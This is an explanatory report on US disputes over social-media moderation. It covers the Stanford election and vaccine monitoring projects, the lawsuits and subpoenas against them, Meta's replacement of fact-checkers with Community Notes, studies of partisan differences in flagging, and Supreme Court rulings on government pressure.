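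The figure of 2,890 comes from the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Background on the SIO's Projects on Social Media*, a fact sheet the group published in March 2023. That is about one in every 7,600 of the 22 million tweets in the collection, so even if Twitter had deleted all 2,890, the accusation would have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

A small number of tweets can still reach a very large audience. About 5.9 million of the 22 million tweets appeared in tickets, or retweeted, quoted or replied to one that did. When Twitter labeled or removed a widely shared original, it affected what many more people saw. RealClearInvestigations' *How the Federal Private Speech Police Operated in Election 2020* (2023), a critical review based on data from nearly 400 tickets, makes this point by noting that people had shared the content millions of times. That is a reasonable argument about influence,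 and it does not depend on the false claim about deletions.

RealClearInvestigations also found that the tickets focused heavily on the right. The Partnership said this was because the right had spread more of the rumors. In the rumors it studied, influential right-leaning accounts collected 17.8 million retweets, compared with 1.9 million for left-leaning accounts, some of which were posting corrections. A sitting Republican president was claiming that the election was rigged, so any fair method would probably have found a large imbalance. But the analysts had chosen which rumors to log, so these figures cannot show that they looked equally hard at both sides. The Partnership concedes in its report that the tickets reflect the biases of the people who could create them.

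Critics had a further reason to question the analysts' judgment, because only 42% of the tickets included a fact-check from an outside source. Some of the others concerned threats, which nobody can fact-check, or rumors too obscure to attract attention. Others concerned claims that were hard to disprove, or exaggerated accounts of real events. A discarded bag of mail, for example, might be real even if the alleged plot behind it was not. Deciding when such framing becomes a violation takes judgment that a political opponent has no particular reason to trust.

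### The Virality Project

The Virality Project applied a similar approach to vaccines. Its *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022) lists seven partner groups, including all four from the election project and two at New York University. The partners monitored social media for seven months, according to Stanford University's *New Report Provides Inside Look and Lessons from Monitoring COVID-19 Anti-Vaccine Narratives*. DiResta says they sent platforms few tickets because they mainly wanted to tell health officials which rumors were spreading, so that the officials could respond. The project published weekly briefings on a public website.

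The most serious complaint about this project is that it treated true statements as a problem. The Washington Times (2023) reported Taibbi's finding that the project worked with six platforms, including Twitter, and flagged views on Covid whether or not they were true. Gutentag and Lowenthal (2023), who worked on the subject with critics of the project, say it encouraged platforms to consider acting on "stories of true vaccine side effects".

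Stanford denied that the project had censored posts about side effects or asked any platform to remove them. In *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal*, DiResta accuses Lowenthal of misrepresenting the work and discusses a cropped email. Stanford's denial and the critics' quotation could both be accurate, because a project can describe a category of post as a concern without asking platforms to remove any particular post. In its fact sheet, Stanford acknowledges that staff had asked platforms which categories interested them, and that some of the rumors staff followed could not yet be judged true or false.

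That was a risky practice during a pandemic. A true account of a side effect may mislead readers about how common it is, but such accounts are also how patients and doctors learn that something might be wrong. A list of categories is much less than an order to delete posts, as the project's defenders say, but the critics are right that a university should be wary of helping a company decide which true stories are a problem.

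### The argument that the government was behind it

The critics needed a federal connection to turn this into a First Amendment case, and they found the start of one in the Partnership's own report. No federal agency had the authority to correct election falsehoods that came from Americans, and the report called this a "critical gap for non-governmental entities to fill". A critic would read this as an admission that academics were doing what the Constitution would have stopped officials from doing.

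The project's origins add to that suspicion. The idea came from four students whom Stanford had funded to work as volunteer interns at CISA. The Observatory's leaders consulted the agency while assembling the coalition and presented the plan to it on July 9, 2020, more than two weeks before the launch. The House Judiciary Committee (2024) went further and concluded that Stanford and its partners had created the project "at the request of DHS/CISA". It argued that the agency had moved from cybersecurity into policing Americans' speech, including true statements that CISA thought lacked context.

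Officials also took part once the work began. The State Department's center filed tickets and received others, and government partners commented in a ticket about a rumor that felt-tip pens would spoil ballots in Arizona. A CISA unit helped pass on election officials' reports. Stamos told House investigators he was not sure why that unit appeared on a particular ticket, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*. In 2021 the National Science Foundation awarded the Observatory $748,437 over five years to study misinformation, although Stanford says no government funds supported the election project or the Virality Project.

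A CISA spokesman told the Washington Examiner that the agency "did not found, fund, or have any role in the management" of the Partnership. The available evidence is consistent with that denial, but it also shows a closer relationship than the denial suggests, because CISA heard the plan early and helped some reports reach the platforms. Stanford denied in its fact sheet that the project was a substitute for government work, although that answer mostly addressed a mistaken claim about a later Homeland Security board. Stanford's denial is hard to reconcile with the report's language about filling a gap.

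The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that officials' contact with the researchers amounted to control. Most of the reports that came through the Center for Internet Security began with local election officials, who often had a practical reason for sending them. One concerned a fake Arizona voting website that asked people for their Social Security numbers. To show control, the critics needed evidence that officials had told the researchers which opinions to suppress, or had pressed platforms to act on the tickets. The platforms declined to act on most of the links, which makes such pressure harder to believe.

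### The subpoena and the interviews

House Republicans created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government in January 2023, soon after winning a majority. It was part of the Judiciary Committee, and Jim Jordan chaired both. Taibbi and Shellenberger testified before it that March. On April 12, Jordan subpoenaed Stanford for records of its contacts with the government and the platforms.

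Committee staff interviewed Kate Starbird, who helped lead the University of Washington's part of the election project, on June 6 and Stamos on June 23. Stamos said he was glad of the chance to correct misperceptions about the two projects, according to a transcript that the House Judiciary Committee later published. The staff asked for confidentiality at the start of his interview to protect the investigation, and they kept the exhibits at the end. The committee therefore had more freedom than its witnesses to choose which evidence to discuss in public, and when.

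Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* accuses Jordan's committee of giving friendly news outlets selected fragments of the documents and misrepresenting them. It also reports that the committee sought records about undergraduate and graduate students and published their names. The Partnership had credited its student contributors by name in 2021, but a credit in a research report carries much less risk than being named in an inquiry into mass censorship, particularly after what had happened to junior employees at Twitter.

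Congress had a legitimate subject to investigate. A group of researchers had a private channel to the largest platforms and had dealt with a federal agency while setting it up. The tickets that Jordan later released let people check both sides' claims. Stanford had said that the Partnership did not recommend what action platforms should take. A federal judge who later reviewed a set of tickets found recommendations to remove posts in some of them. Stanford's error was small compared with the claim about 22 million tweets, but it concerned the point in dispute and gave critics a reason to doubt the rest of the fact sheet.

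### The lawsuit and the wind-down

In May 2023, while Stanford was still dealing with the subpoena, America First Legal, a group founded by longtime Trump adviser Stephen Miller, filed *Hines v. Stamos*. It represented Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who had campaigned against Covid restrictions. The defendants included Stamos, DiResta and Starbird as individuals, as well as Stanford, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's lab.

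The complaint called the two projects "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history" and sought damages for a class of millions of people. Because the defendants were private parties, the plaintiffs accused them of conspiring with the federal government. The case went to Judge Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee who was already hearing the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. DiResta believes that America First Legal chose Hines, whom she had never heard of, to get that judge.

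Doughty's July 4, 2023 ruling in the other case added to the pressure on DiResta. She says it quoted her four times as saying that the Partnership was designed to get around legal limits, in words she never used. News coverage and threats followed. She felt unable to correct Doughty in public because he would also decide her own case. In December 2023, Stanford filed a brief in the Supreme Court. According to the university's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*, Stanford objected to the claim that its researchers became government actors simply by communicating with federal officials about their work.

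By June 2024, conservative groups had sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal defense. Stamos had stepped down as director the previous November. Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that another employee's contract was expiring and that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for work. The group would not research the 2024 election or later ones. Its child safety work, academic journal and annual conference would continue under Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor.

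Stanford disputed the report's headline, telling Platformer that the Observatory's work was continuing under new leadership, including its child safety research, journal, conference and a teaching program. The university also said it was "deeply concerned" about lawsuits and congressional investigations that chilled academic research. The Observatory separately said that its founding grants were running out. Its main funders at the time of the 2020 election were Craig Newmark's philanthropy and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation.

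Stanford and Platformer disagreed more about the word "dismantled" than about the facts. The university kept the parts of the Observatory that had caused little political trouble, and its statement did not mention election research. It is harder to establish how much of that was a response to the attacks. New groups often struggle when their first grants end, and Stanford never said that it had given in to Congress. Still, the legal bills would have made the Observatory harder to sustain, and donors considering a new grant would have had to expect more subpoenas. DiResta attributes the closure to the lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure together. She has an obvious interest in the question, but she also credits Stanford with paying for the defense, and her explanation fits the timing.

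### The University of Washington and the cancelled grants

The University of Washington's center faced much of the same pressure but kept operating. The committee questioned Starbird before it questioned Stamos, and America First Legal sued her too. Starbird was an associate professor at a public university, as she confirmed in an interview published by the House Judiciary Committee. *The Long Fuse* describes her center's contributing team as led by three founding faculty members. The Stanford group depended more on staff like DiResta, whose job could end when a contract did.

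The center was also larger. *Attacked by conservatives, UW misinformation researcher gears up for 2024*, a newspaper profile of Starbird, reported that it had about 40 people and that the Knight Foundation had given $5 million to create it. It was preparing to study the 2024 election, work that the Stanford group gave up. Two cases are too few to prove why the outcomes differed, but secure faculty jobs and a large founding grant probably helped. It is also harder for a university to drop a subject quietly when professors in several departments have built their research around it.

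Federal funding left both groups vulnerable. The Senate letter of December 2023 had drawn attention to a $2.25 million National Science Foundation award for the Washington center's work. Shellenberger had asked Congress to end such funding, and in 2025 the Trump administration ended much of it without a new law. That April, the foundation announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It cancelled hundreds of active grants that month, including some for projects on misinformation and on diversity in science.

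The best argument for the cancellations is that the government should not pay anyone to decide which political claims are false, even someone who has no power to remove those claims. But the policy was much broader than the complaint about tickets because it applied to a field of study. A scientist who had never contacted a platform could lose a grant for studying how rumors spread. Lawsuits and subpoenas had at least required someone to name a person or institution and describe what they had done.

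### The dismissal of *Hines v. Stamos*

In December 2024, Doughty let the plaintiffs in the lawsuit collect evidence on a preliminary issue, whether the court had the power to hear their case. The court had not yet considered whether anyone had censored them. America First Legal declared victory and predicted that the documents would show the defendants' efforts to censor people. The Observatory's election research had ended six months earlier.

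Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Neither Hoft nor Hines could tie an account restriction to anything the researchers had done. Doughty agreed with the defendants that the evidence had "confirmed the absence of any factual basis" for concluding that they had coerced a platform into censoring the plaintiffs.

Hines had the weaker claim. Her content appeared in one ticket across both projects, after an outsider sent the Partnership a list of pages to check. An analyst marked the ticket out of scope because it contained nothing about the election. Nobody had flagged her posts to Facebook, which restricted her group citing its own policy on inauthentic behavior. Techdirt's *Stanford stories*, which is scathing about the lawsuit, quotes Doughty's conclusion that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar".

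Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved The Gateway Pundit, and the defendants had sent some of them to platforms, sometimes with a recommendation to remove a post. In some tickets the platform replied that it was reviewing the post, in others that the post broke no rule, and in others that it had acted on the post or had already labeled it. DiResta says Facebook had applied one such label hours before the Partnership's flag arrived. None of the tickets showed that a platform had acted because of the flag. Twitter suspended Hoft's account in February 2021, months after the election monitoring ended, and the plaintiffs found nothing to connect the suspension to the researchers.

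The plaintiffs had alleged a conspiracy against millions of people, but even after obtaining documents from the defendants, they could not trace one restriction on their own accounts to it. Doughty had been unusually receptive to their theory. His ruling does not establish that the flags had no effect. A platform that "actioned" a post after receiving a ticket may well have done so because of the ticket, but this is hard for a user to prove without seeing the platform's internal reasoning. Doughty also did not decide whether the researchers had been right to recommend removals.

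The defendants won on a threshold question, which courts can sometimes settle within months, but the ruling took more than three years. During that time Stanford kept paying lawyers, and the researchers had to be careful about what they said in public. Techdirt reports that many people in the field cut back their research or changed jobs. America First Legal could announce its accusations in a press release on the day it sued, and it lost little when the judge rejected them. DiResta argues that this imbalance was the purpose of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs may have sincerely believed that they had been censored, but the lawsuit burdened the defendants either way. The dismissal did not restore DiResta's job or Stanford's election research, which had ended two years earlier.

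## Meta's end of third-party fact-checking

Facebook was free to ignore the Stanford researchers' tickets, but it had a more formal arrangement with professional fact-checkers, whose ratings could make a post lose most of its audience. Its parent company, now called Meta, started the fact-checking program in December 2016, a month after Trump first won the presidency. On January 7, 2025, thirteen days before his second term began, Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States.

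### How the program worked

Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025) explains that checkers needed certification from the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, a similar body. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit that also owns PolitiFact, one of the first US partners. Meta decided what the checkers could rate and, according to PolitiFact, exempted politicians' speech from the start. Meta also defined each rating, but the checkers chose which one to apply. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024) says that the company did not change their choices.

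If a fact-checker rated a doctored photograph of a flood "Altered", Meta would label it, notify the person who posted it and show it to fewer people. Software would then find and label identical images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information*. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reported that articles rated false lost over 80% of their future views on average. Posts rated "Missing context" generally got a label but kept their reach, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

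The fact-checkers could not remove posts. Meta made removal decisions under its own rules, and it consulted other experts about false claims that might lead to imminent violence. Neil Brown, Poynter's president, relied on this distinction when he said that "fact-checkers never censored anything" (Poynter, 2025). He was right about removals, but a user who loses most of their audience through a demotion has still been penalized, and may not care that Meta applied the penalty and a fact-checker only triggered it. Meta could have answered that complaint by keeping the labels and dropping the demotions.

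### The January 2025 announcement

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes in a video. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to return to the company's "roots around free expression". He complained that the fact-checkers were too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created" (GMA Network).

Meta also dropped restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, and began recommending more political posts. Its software would keep scanning for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, but Meta would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg said he would move the trust and safety teams out of California and base US content review in Texas. He also promised to work with Trump against foreign governments that wanted more censorship.

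The new hate-speech rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, and no longer expressly banned referring to women as household objects. Joel Kaplan, Meta's new policy chief, argued that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. That is a serious argument for looser rules in general, but it is harder to apply to the rule on mental illness, because Meta still banned the same insult against other protected groups. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes, but hoped that the company would relax its rules evenly and not only on subjects prominent in US politics.

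The move to Texas may have changed little. In *Let's fact-check Mark Zuckerberg's fact-checking announcement*, Mantzarlis (2025) suggested it could be a "sleight of hand" if most of the moderators already worked there. He had once run the International Fact-Checking Network, so he was not a neutral observer.

Meta had ten fact-checking partners in the United States. One of them, Lead Stories, first learned of the decision from media reports and a press release, according to *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking Partnership in the U.S.* (Schenk, 2025). Meta kept the program in other countries. It began testing the replacement, Community Notes, in March 2025 and closed the US program about three weeks later, when the first notes appeared publicly.

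### How a note qualifies

Community Notes are short notes that users write to add context to a post. Meta shows a note only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. It built its version from the open-source code of X, formerly Twitter. In its request for the Oversight Board's advice, Meta (2025) explains that contributors must be over 18 and have had an account for at least six months. A note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Other contributors rate it as helpful or not without seeing who wrote it.

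The software does not know which party anyone supports, so it estimates viewpoints from past ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the formula that Twitter used in the pilot version:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, *μ*, is how readily raters in general find notes helpful, and *i*(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The two *f* terms represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is high when the two match. The remaining term, *i*(note), measures how helpful people found the note after the software has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. Twitter displayed a note if this score reached 0.40.

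For example, suppose two camps of equally generous raters have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and *μ* is 0.5. Fifty people rate a note about a senator's tax claim. All 45 raters from the first camp find it helpful, and all five from the second do not. Viewpoint alone can explain these ratings. If *f*(note) is 0.5 and *i*(note) is 0, the formula predicts 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. The note scores 0 and stays hidden, although 90% of its raters found it helpful. Twitter's earlier system, which required 84% approval, would have accepted it.

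A second note gets only ten ratings, five from each camp, and all ten rate it helpful. The ratings don't differ by viewpoint, so *f*(note) is 0 and *i*(note) must be 0.5, which is high enough for the note to be displayed. The real calculation also shrinks the scores somewhat, to avoid promoting notes based on little evidence. Meta has not published its own threshold.

Wojcik and colleagues tested the system in a survey of Twitter users in April 2022. People who saw the notes it selected were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers worked for Twitter and were evaluating its product, but they randomly assigned who saw a note. They also cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favor one side. A method that requires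 agreement from both sides is attractive if much of the audience distrusts fact-checkers.

The two systems also differ in what they cover and what happens to a post afterward:

| | Third-party fact-checking | Community Notes on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A certified organization | Contributors who usually disagree |
| Politicians' posts and opinions | Exempt | Eligible |
| Paid ads | Eligible | Not eligible |
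| Effect on reach | Lower if rated False, Altered or Partly false | None |
| Appeal by the person who posted | Yes | None as of early 2026 |

### Why Meta did it

Zuckerberg had expressed similar views before the 2024 election. He defended free expression in a 2019 speech at Georgetown University. On August 26, 2024, he wrote to Representative Jim Jordan that Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured our team for months" to censor some Covid posts, as quoted in Mace (2024), a Republican congresswoman's letter to the White House. He called the pressure wrong and regretted that Meta had not been "more outspoken about it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Whether the pressure was also unlawful was a question for the courts.

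Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that Facebook should not have demoted the Hunter Biden laptop story while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. He was criticizing Facebook's procedure and did not accuse the fact-checkers of bias. He accepted that Meta was responsible for its decisions and wrote that it should not compromise its standards under pressure from any administration, in either direction.

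The letter can fairly be counted as evidence of conviction, since Biden was still president when Zuckerberg wrote it. But even if it was sincere, it could also have been politically useful, because Jordan was investigating Meta and Trump might soon return to office. The Hill's *House Republicans take victory lap over Mark Zuckerberg letter* (2024) describes how quickly members of Congress used it to support their accusations of censorship.

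Meta's error rate is a second possible explanation. Kaplan estimated that one or two of every ten enforcement actions might have been mistakes, when Meta was removing millions of posts a day. That was a good reason to make the software more cautious, but those errors came from Meta's own moderation, and the company gave no comparable figure for the fact-checkers. The Journal (2025), an Irish news site, cites an earlier Meta survey in which 63% of people who had seen the fact-checking warnings thought Meta applied them fairly. Given that result, it seems unlikely that the program had destroyed more trust than it created.

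Cost probably had little to do with Meta's decision. Press Gazette reports that Meta paid Full Fact, a British charity, £373,510 for fact-checking in 2023. If the ten US partners had each received the same amount, Meta would have spent about $5 million a year on them. Even ten times that would have been trivial next to its 2024 profit of more than $60 billion. The money mattered more to the partners. PolitiFact earned over 5% of its 2024 revenue from the program, according to Fox News.

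The remaining explanation is fear of Trump. Meta had suspended Trump's accounts after the attack on the Capitol and restored them in 2023. Trump repeatedly accused Zuckerberg of interfering in the 2020 election, and in 2024 threatened him with prison. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats. PolitiFact reports that Trump replied, "Probably, yeah." He added that Meta had "come a long way".

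The timing is better evidence of Zuckerberg's motives than Trump's answer, since Trump was stating his own belief and had every reason to claim credit. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that Zuckerberg named the recent elections as a catalyst. *Meta threads community notes leaks* cites the journalist Alex Heath's report that Community Notes had not been on Meta's product roadmap before the week of the announcement. If Heath is right, Meta announced a replacement for an eight-year-old program before its engineers had planned one. The two-month gap before testing began fits his report.

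Zuckerberg's beliefs probably explain the direction of the changes, and the election probably explains their timing in January 2025. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without seeing Meta's private messages. The cause made little difference to the fact-checkers, because they had no contract or public standing that could protect them if one executive changed his mind.

### Testing the charge of bias

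Zuckerberg's main accusation was that the fact-checkers were biased. To test this directly, a researcher would need every post they could have rated, including those they did not. Two studies of Twitter address the related question of whether unequal penalties show unequal treatment.

Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues published the first in *Nature*. They identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. This gap is weaker evidence of bias once one accounts for what the two groups posted.

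The researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, ranging from mainstream outlets to fake news. Because the fact-checkers might themselves be biased, they also collected ratings from groups of ordinary people balanced by party. By either measure, users of Trump hashtags had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) reports similar patterns in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

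A neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have produced unequal suspensions, but the researchers say their analysis cannot rule out bias. The study also does not establish why Twitter suspended each account. In January 2021, during the study period, the company removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, so many of the suspensions may have had little to do with low-quality links. The sample covered politically active users around one election and does not describe conservatives in general. A later study, *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, found that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms in January 2024, which makes it less likely that Twitter in 2020 was a special case.

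Ratings of whole websites may be weak evidence about individual posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided that problem in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* by using Community Notes on X. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that contributors proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They estimated each poster's party from the accounts they followed, and used a language model to read recent tweets when those estimates disagreed or were missing.

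Of the notes contributors proposed, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Raters from different sides then approved 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts and 6.8% of those on Democratic posts. Democrats may have been keener to write notes, but that would not by itself explain the difference in approval rates. In total, 13,658 approved notes were on Republican posts, 2.3 times as many as the 5,911 on Democratic posts. The gap was widest for health, where Republicans had written 82% of the posts with approved notes.

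Renault and colleagues checked whether the result arose because X had more Republicans. In a random sample of 474,394 tweets, Democrats still posted more, even after a large rise in Republican activity since Musk's takeover. The researchers also argue that a surplus of Democratic note-writers can't explain the result. If Democrats had been attaching weak notes to Republican posts, raters from the other side should have rejected more of them, which would have narrowed the gap at the rating stage, but the gap widened.

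This evidence is good but not conclusive. Raters can only approve notes that someone has written, so if left-leaning contributors are more numerous or better at finding sources, they will catch more of the other side's errors. Raters can also agree on a note that is wrong. Still, these raters used a platform owned by a prominent Trump supporter, and their judgments leaned the same way as the penalties that conservatives had blamed on bias.

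If Meta's users behave like those on X, Republicans will continue to receive more corrections than Democrats under Community Notes. But Meta has removed the penalty for being corrected, so a post with a note keeps its full reach.

### What notes cover and how fast they appear

Notes on Meta's platforms started slowly. In September 2025, the company said 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which it had published about 900 (6%). A year later it reported more than 1.4 million US contributors and over 50,000 notes, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta also says that on a typical day it now labels twice as many US posts with notes as it did with fact-checks.

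That comparison leaves out which posts get notes. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of them carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program was newer than X's and needed time.

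Indicator's test measures how often users correct the claims that AFP chose to check. A critic of fact-checkers might object to those choices, although false claims about vaccines and elections were a large part of the reason for having a program. Raters agree more easily about uncontroversial subjects. One submission to the Oversight Board found that about half of the notes it examined concerned soft news, such as culture and lifestyle, while well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished.

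Most of the evidence about how quickly notes appear comes from X. Meta gave the Oversight Board its average time to reach agreement in confidence. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, cites one study of X in which 8.3% of proposed notes qualified, after an average delay of 26 hours. Another analysis put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post. By then, most people who will ever see a viral post have already seen it. During the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the unrest, and one of those posts received a note.

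The Board had previously found that professional fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. Its 2026 opinion did not compare how well the two systems worked in the United States. As of March 2026, Meta had not released the data outsiders would need to make that comparison.

Volunteer-written notes also rely partly on professional fact-checkers. One study found that fact-checking organizations were the third most cited kind of source in X's notes. If those organizations lose funding, volunteers will have fewer reliable sources to link to. Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, reportedly with less funding. In September it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped they would replace fact-checkers there too.

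### Errors and harmful content

In a mid-2025 report quoted in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Meta claimed that its weekly enforcement errors in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. This benefits people whose posts Meta would have wrongly removed. But a company can also cut its errors by enforcing less, as Social Media Today pointed out about an earlier figure. If Meta removes half as many posts with the same accuracy, it makes half as many mistakes but also misses more violations.

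A better test is enforcement precision, which Meta put at about 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, close to the 91% on Facebook. Kaplan's estimate of one or two mistakes in every ten implied 80 to 90%, so accuracy seems to have improved, though probably by much less than 75%. The improvement was not steady, since Meta reported that a software bug briefly more than doubled false positives in late 2025.

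Meta's estimates, based on samples of what users see, show no general surge in harmful posts, though critics had predicted one. In the third quarter of 2025, the company reported more nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram and more bullying on Facebook, but attributed most of the rise to changes in how reviewers labeled the samples. By mid-2026, nudity had fallen to between 0.07% and 0.08% of views on Facebook. Graphic violence had risen from about 0.15% to 0.20% since the end of 2025, which Meta blamed on real-world events.

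These estimates cannot settle the argument about hate speech, because Meta counts only posts that break its current rules. A post calling gay people mentally ill could count as a violation in 2024 but not in 2026. Even a tenfold increase in such posts would not have changed the published rate of hateful conduct.

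## What courts decided about government pressure for and against moderation

In August 2024, Zuckerberg complained that the Biden administration had pressured Meta over Covid posts. The Supreme Court had just ruled in a lawsuit about that pressure, in which Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused federal officials of pushing platforms to remove lawful speech. The plaintiffs failed to prove standing and later settled with an administration that agreed with them. In 2026, a coalition of technology researchers argued in court that the Trump administration was using visas and deportation to punish people who favored moderation. The coalition won an early ruling, which was still in force in late October 2026.

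### The injunction against the Biden administration

On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana ruled for the states in *Missouri v. Biden*. His order barred officials from meeting with platforms "for the purpose of urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. It covered 21 named services, including Discord and China's WeChat, and "like companies". It also barred officials from working with the Stanford Internet Observatory on projects with that purpose. The order made exceptions for matters such as crime and national security, but an official who politely asked Facebook to take down a vaccine rumor could still have violated it.

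On appeal, the Fifth Circuit reduced the number of officials covered by Doughty's injunction but mostly agreed with him about the facts. According to Justia's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the court held that officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms, and so turned private moderation decisions into government action. According to the Supreme Court's docket for *Murthy v. Missouri* (2023), Justice Samuel Alito paused the injunction in September 2023. The full Court agreed in October to hear the case and kept the injunction on hold.

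### The strongest evidence of pressure

The best evidence of government pressure concerns the White House and Facebook in 2021. Justice Alito (2024) set it out in his dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch. In March, Andy Slavitt, a White House Covid adviser, complained to Facebook about vaccine misinformation and wrote that officials were considering their options. On July 16, President Biden said of the platforms, "They're killing people." A few days later, his communications director said the White House was reviewing whether platforms should be legally accountable for misinformation. That threatened Section 230, the law that shields them from most lawsuits over users' posts.

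Facebook seems to have responded to the pressure. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's list of Doughty's findings includes a message to the Surgeon General that Facebook was "keen to find a way to deescalate". The company then removed more accounts connected to the "disinformation dozen", twelve people whom a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, had blamed for much of the anti-vaccine content online. Alito also cited internal emails in which Facebook employees worried about a long quarrel with an administration whose help the company needed on other matters.

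Other findings were weaker. Doughty inferred from the timing that platforms "seemingly fell in line" after meeting with the Surgeon General's office. He also found that Twitter had set up a streamlined process for censorship requests after the White House bombarded it with them. But when the Supreme Court (2024) checked the record, it found that a White House official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting similar problems.

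### Why the plaintiffs lost

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs on June 26, 2024, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The plaintiffs wanted an order controlling what officials did in the future, so proof of past censorship was not enough. They had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something a particular official did.

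Howe reports in *Justices side with Biden over government's influence on social media content moderation* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found no such "concrete link." The platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgment. Facebook, for example, had expanded its Covid rules in early February 2021, before the White House officials began contacting it. Barrett also faulted the Fifth Circuit for treating the officials, the platforms and the plaintiffs each as a single unit. A White House threat to Facebook does not prove that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) caused Twitter to suspend someone.

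Jill Hines, the Louisiana activist, had the best claim, but Facebook had started restricting her pages before most of its contacts with the officials, and those contacts had largely faded by the time she joined the lawsuit. Alito thought she had shown enough. He called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional" and warned that others would learn from the ruling that a sophisticated campaign of coercion could succeed. Truth on the Market's *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* (2024) also criticizes the outcome but is more positive about the Court's acceptance that platforms may publish or reject what they like.

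Alito's worry is reasonable. Users rarely see a platform's messages with officials, which is part of why Hines and Jim Hoft later lost *Hines v. Stamos*. But if users didn't have to show causation, they could get a court order against an official over a decision that Facebook would have made anyway. Because the majority's rule makes even a good case hard to bring, some Democrats were wrong to treat the ruling as proof that the administration had behaved properly.

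### When persuasion becomes coercion

Four weeks earlier, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court had unanimously explained what an unlawful threat looks like. The case concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief regulator of insurance and banking. After a school shooting in 2018, she met with executives of the insurer Lloyd's, which underwrote policies for members of the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA's complaint, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. Vullo then sent guidance letters encouraging every insurer and bank she regulated to review its ties with the NRA.

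The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A plaintiff has to describe conduct that could reasonably be understood, in context, as a government threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's authority, what the official said and how the recipient reacted. An offer to overlook violations can count as a threat. Vullo's conduct could violate the First Amendment even though she had pressured the NRA's business partners instead of the NRA itself, and even though some of the insurance policies were illegal.

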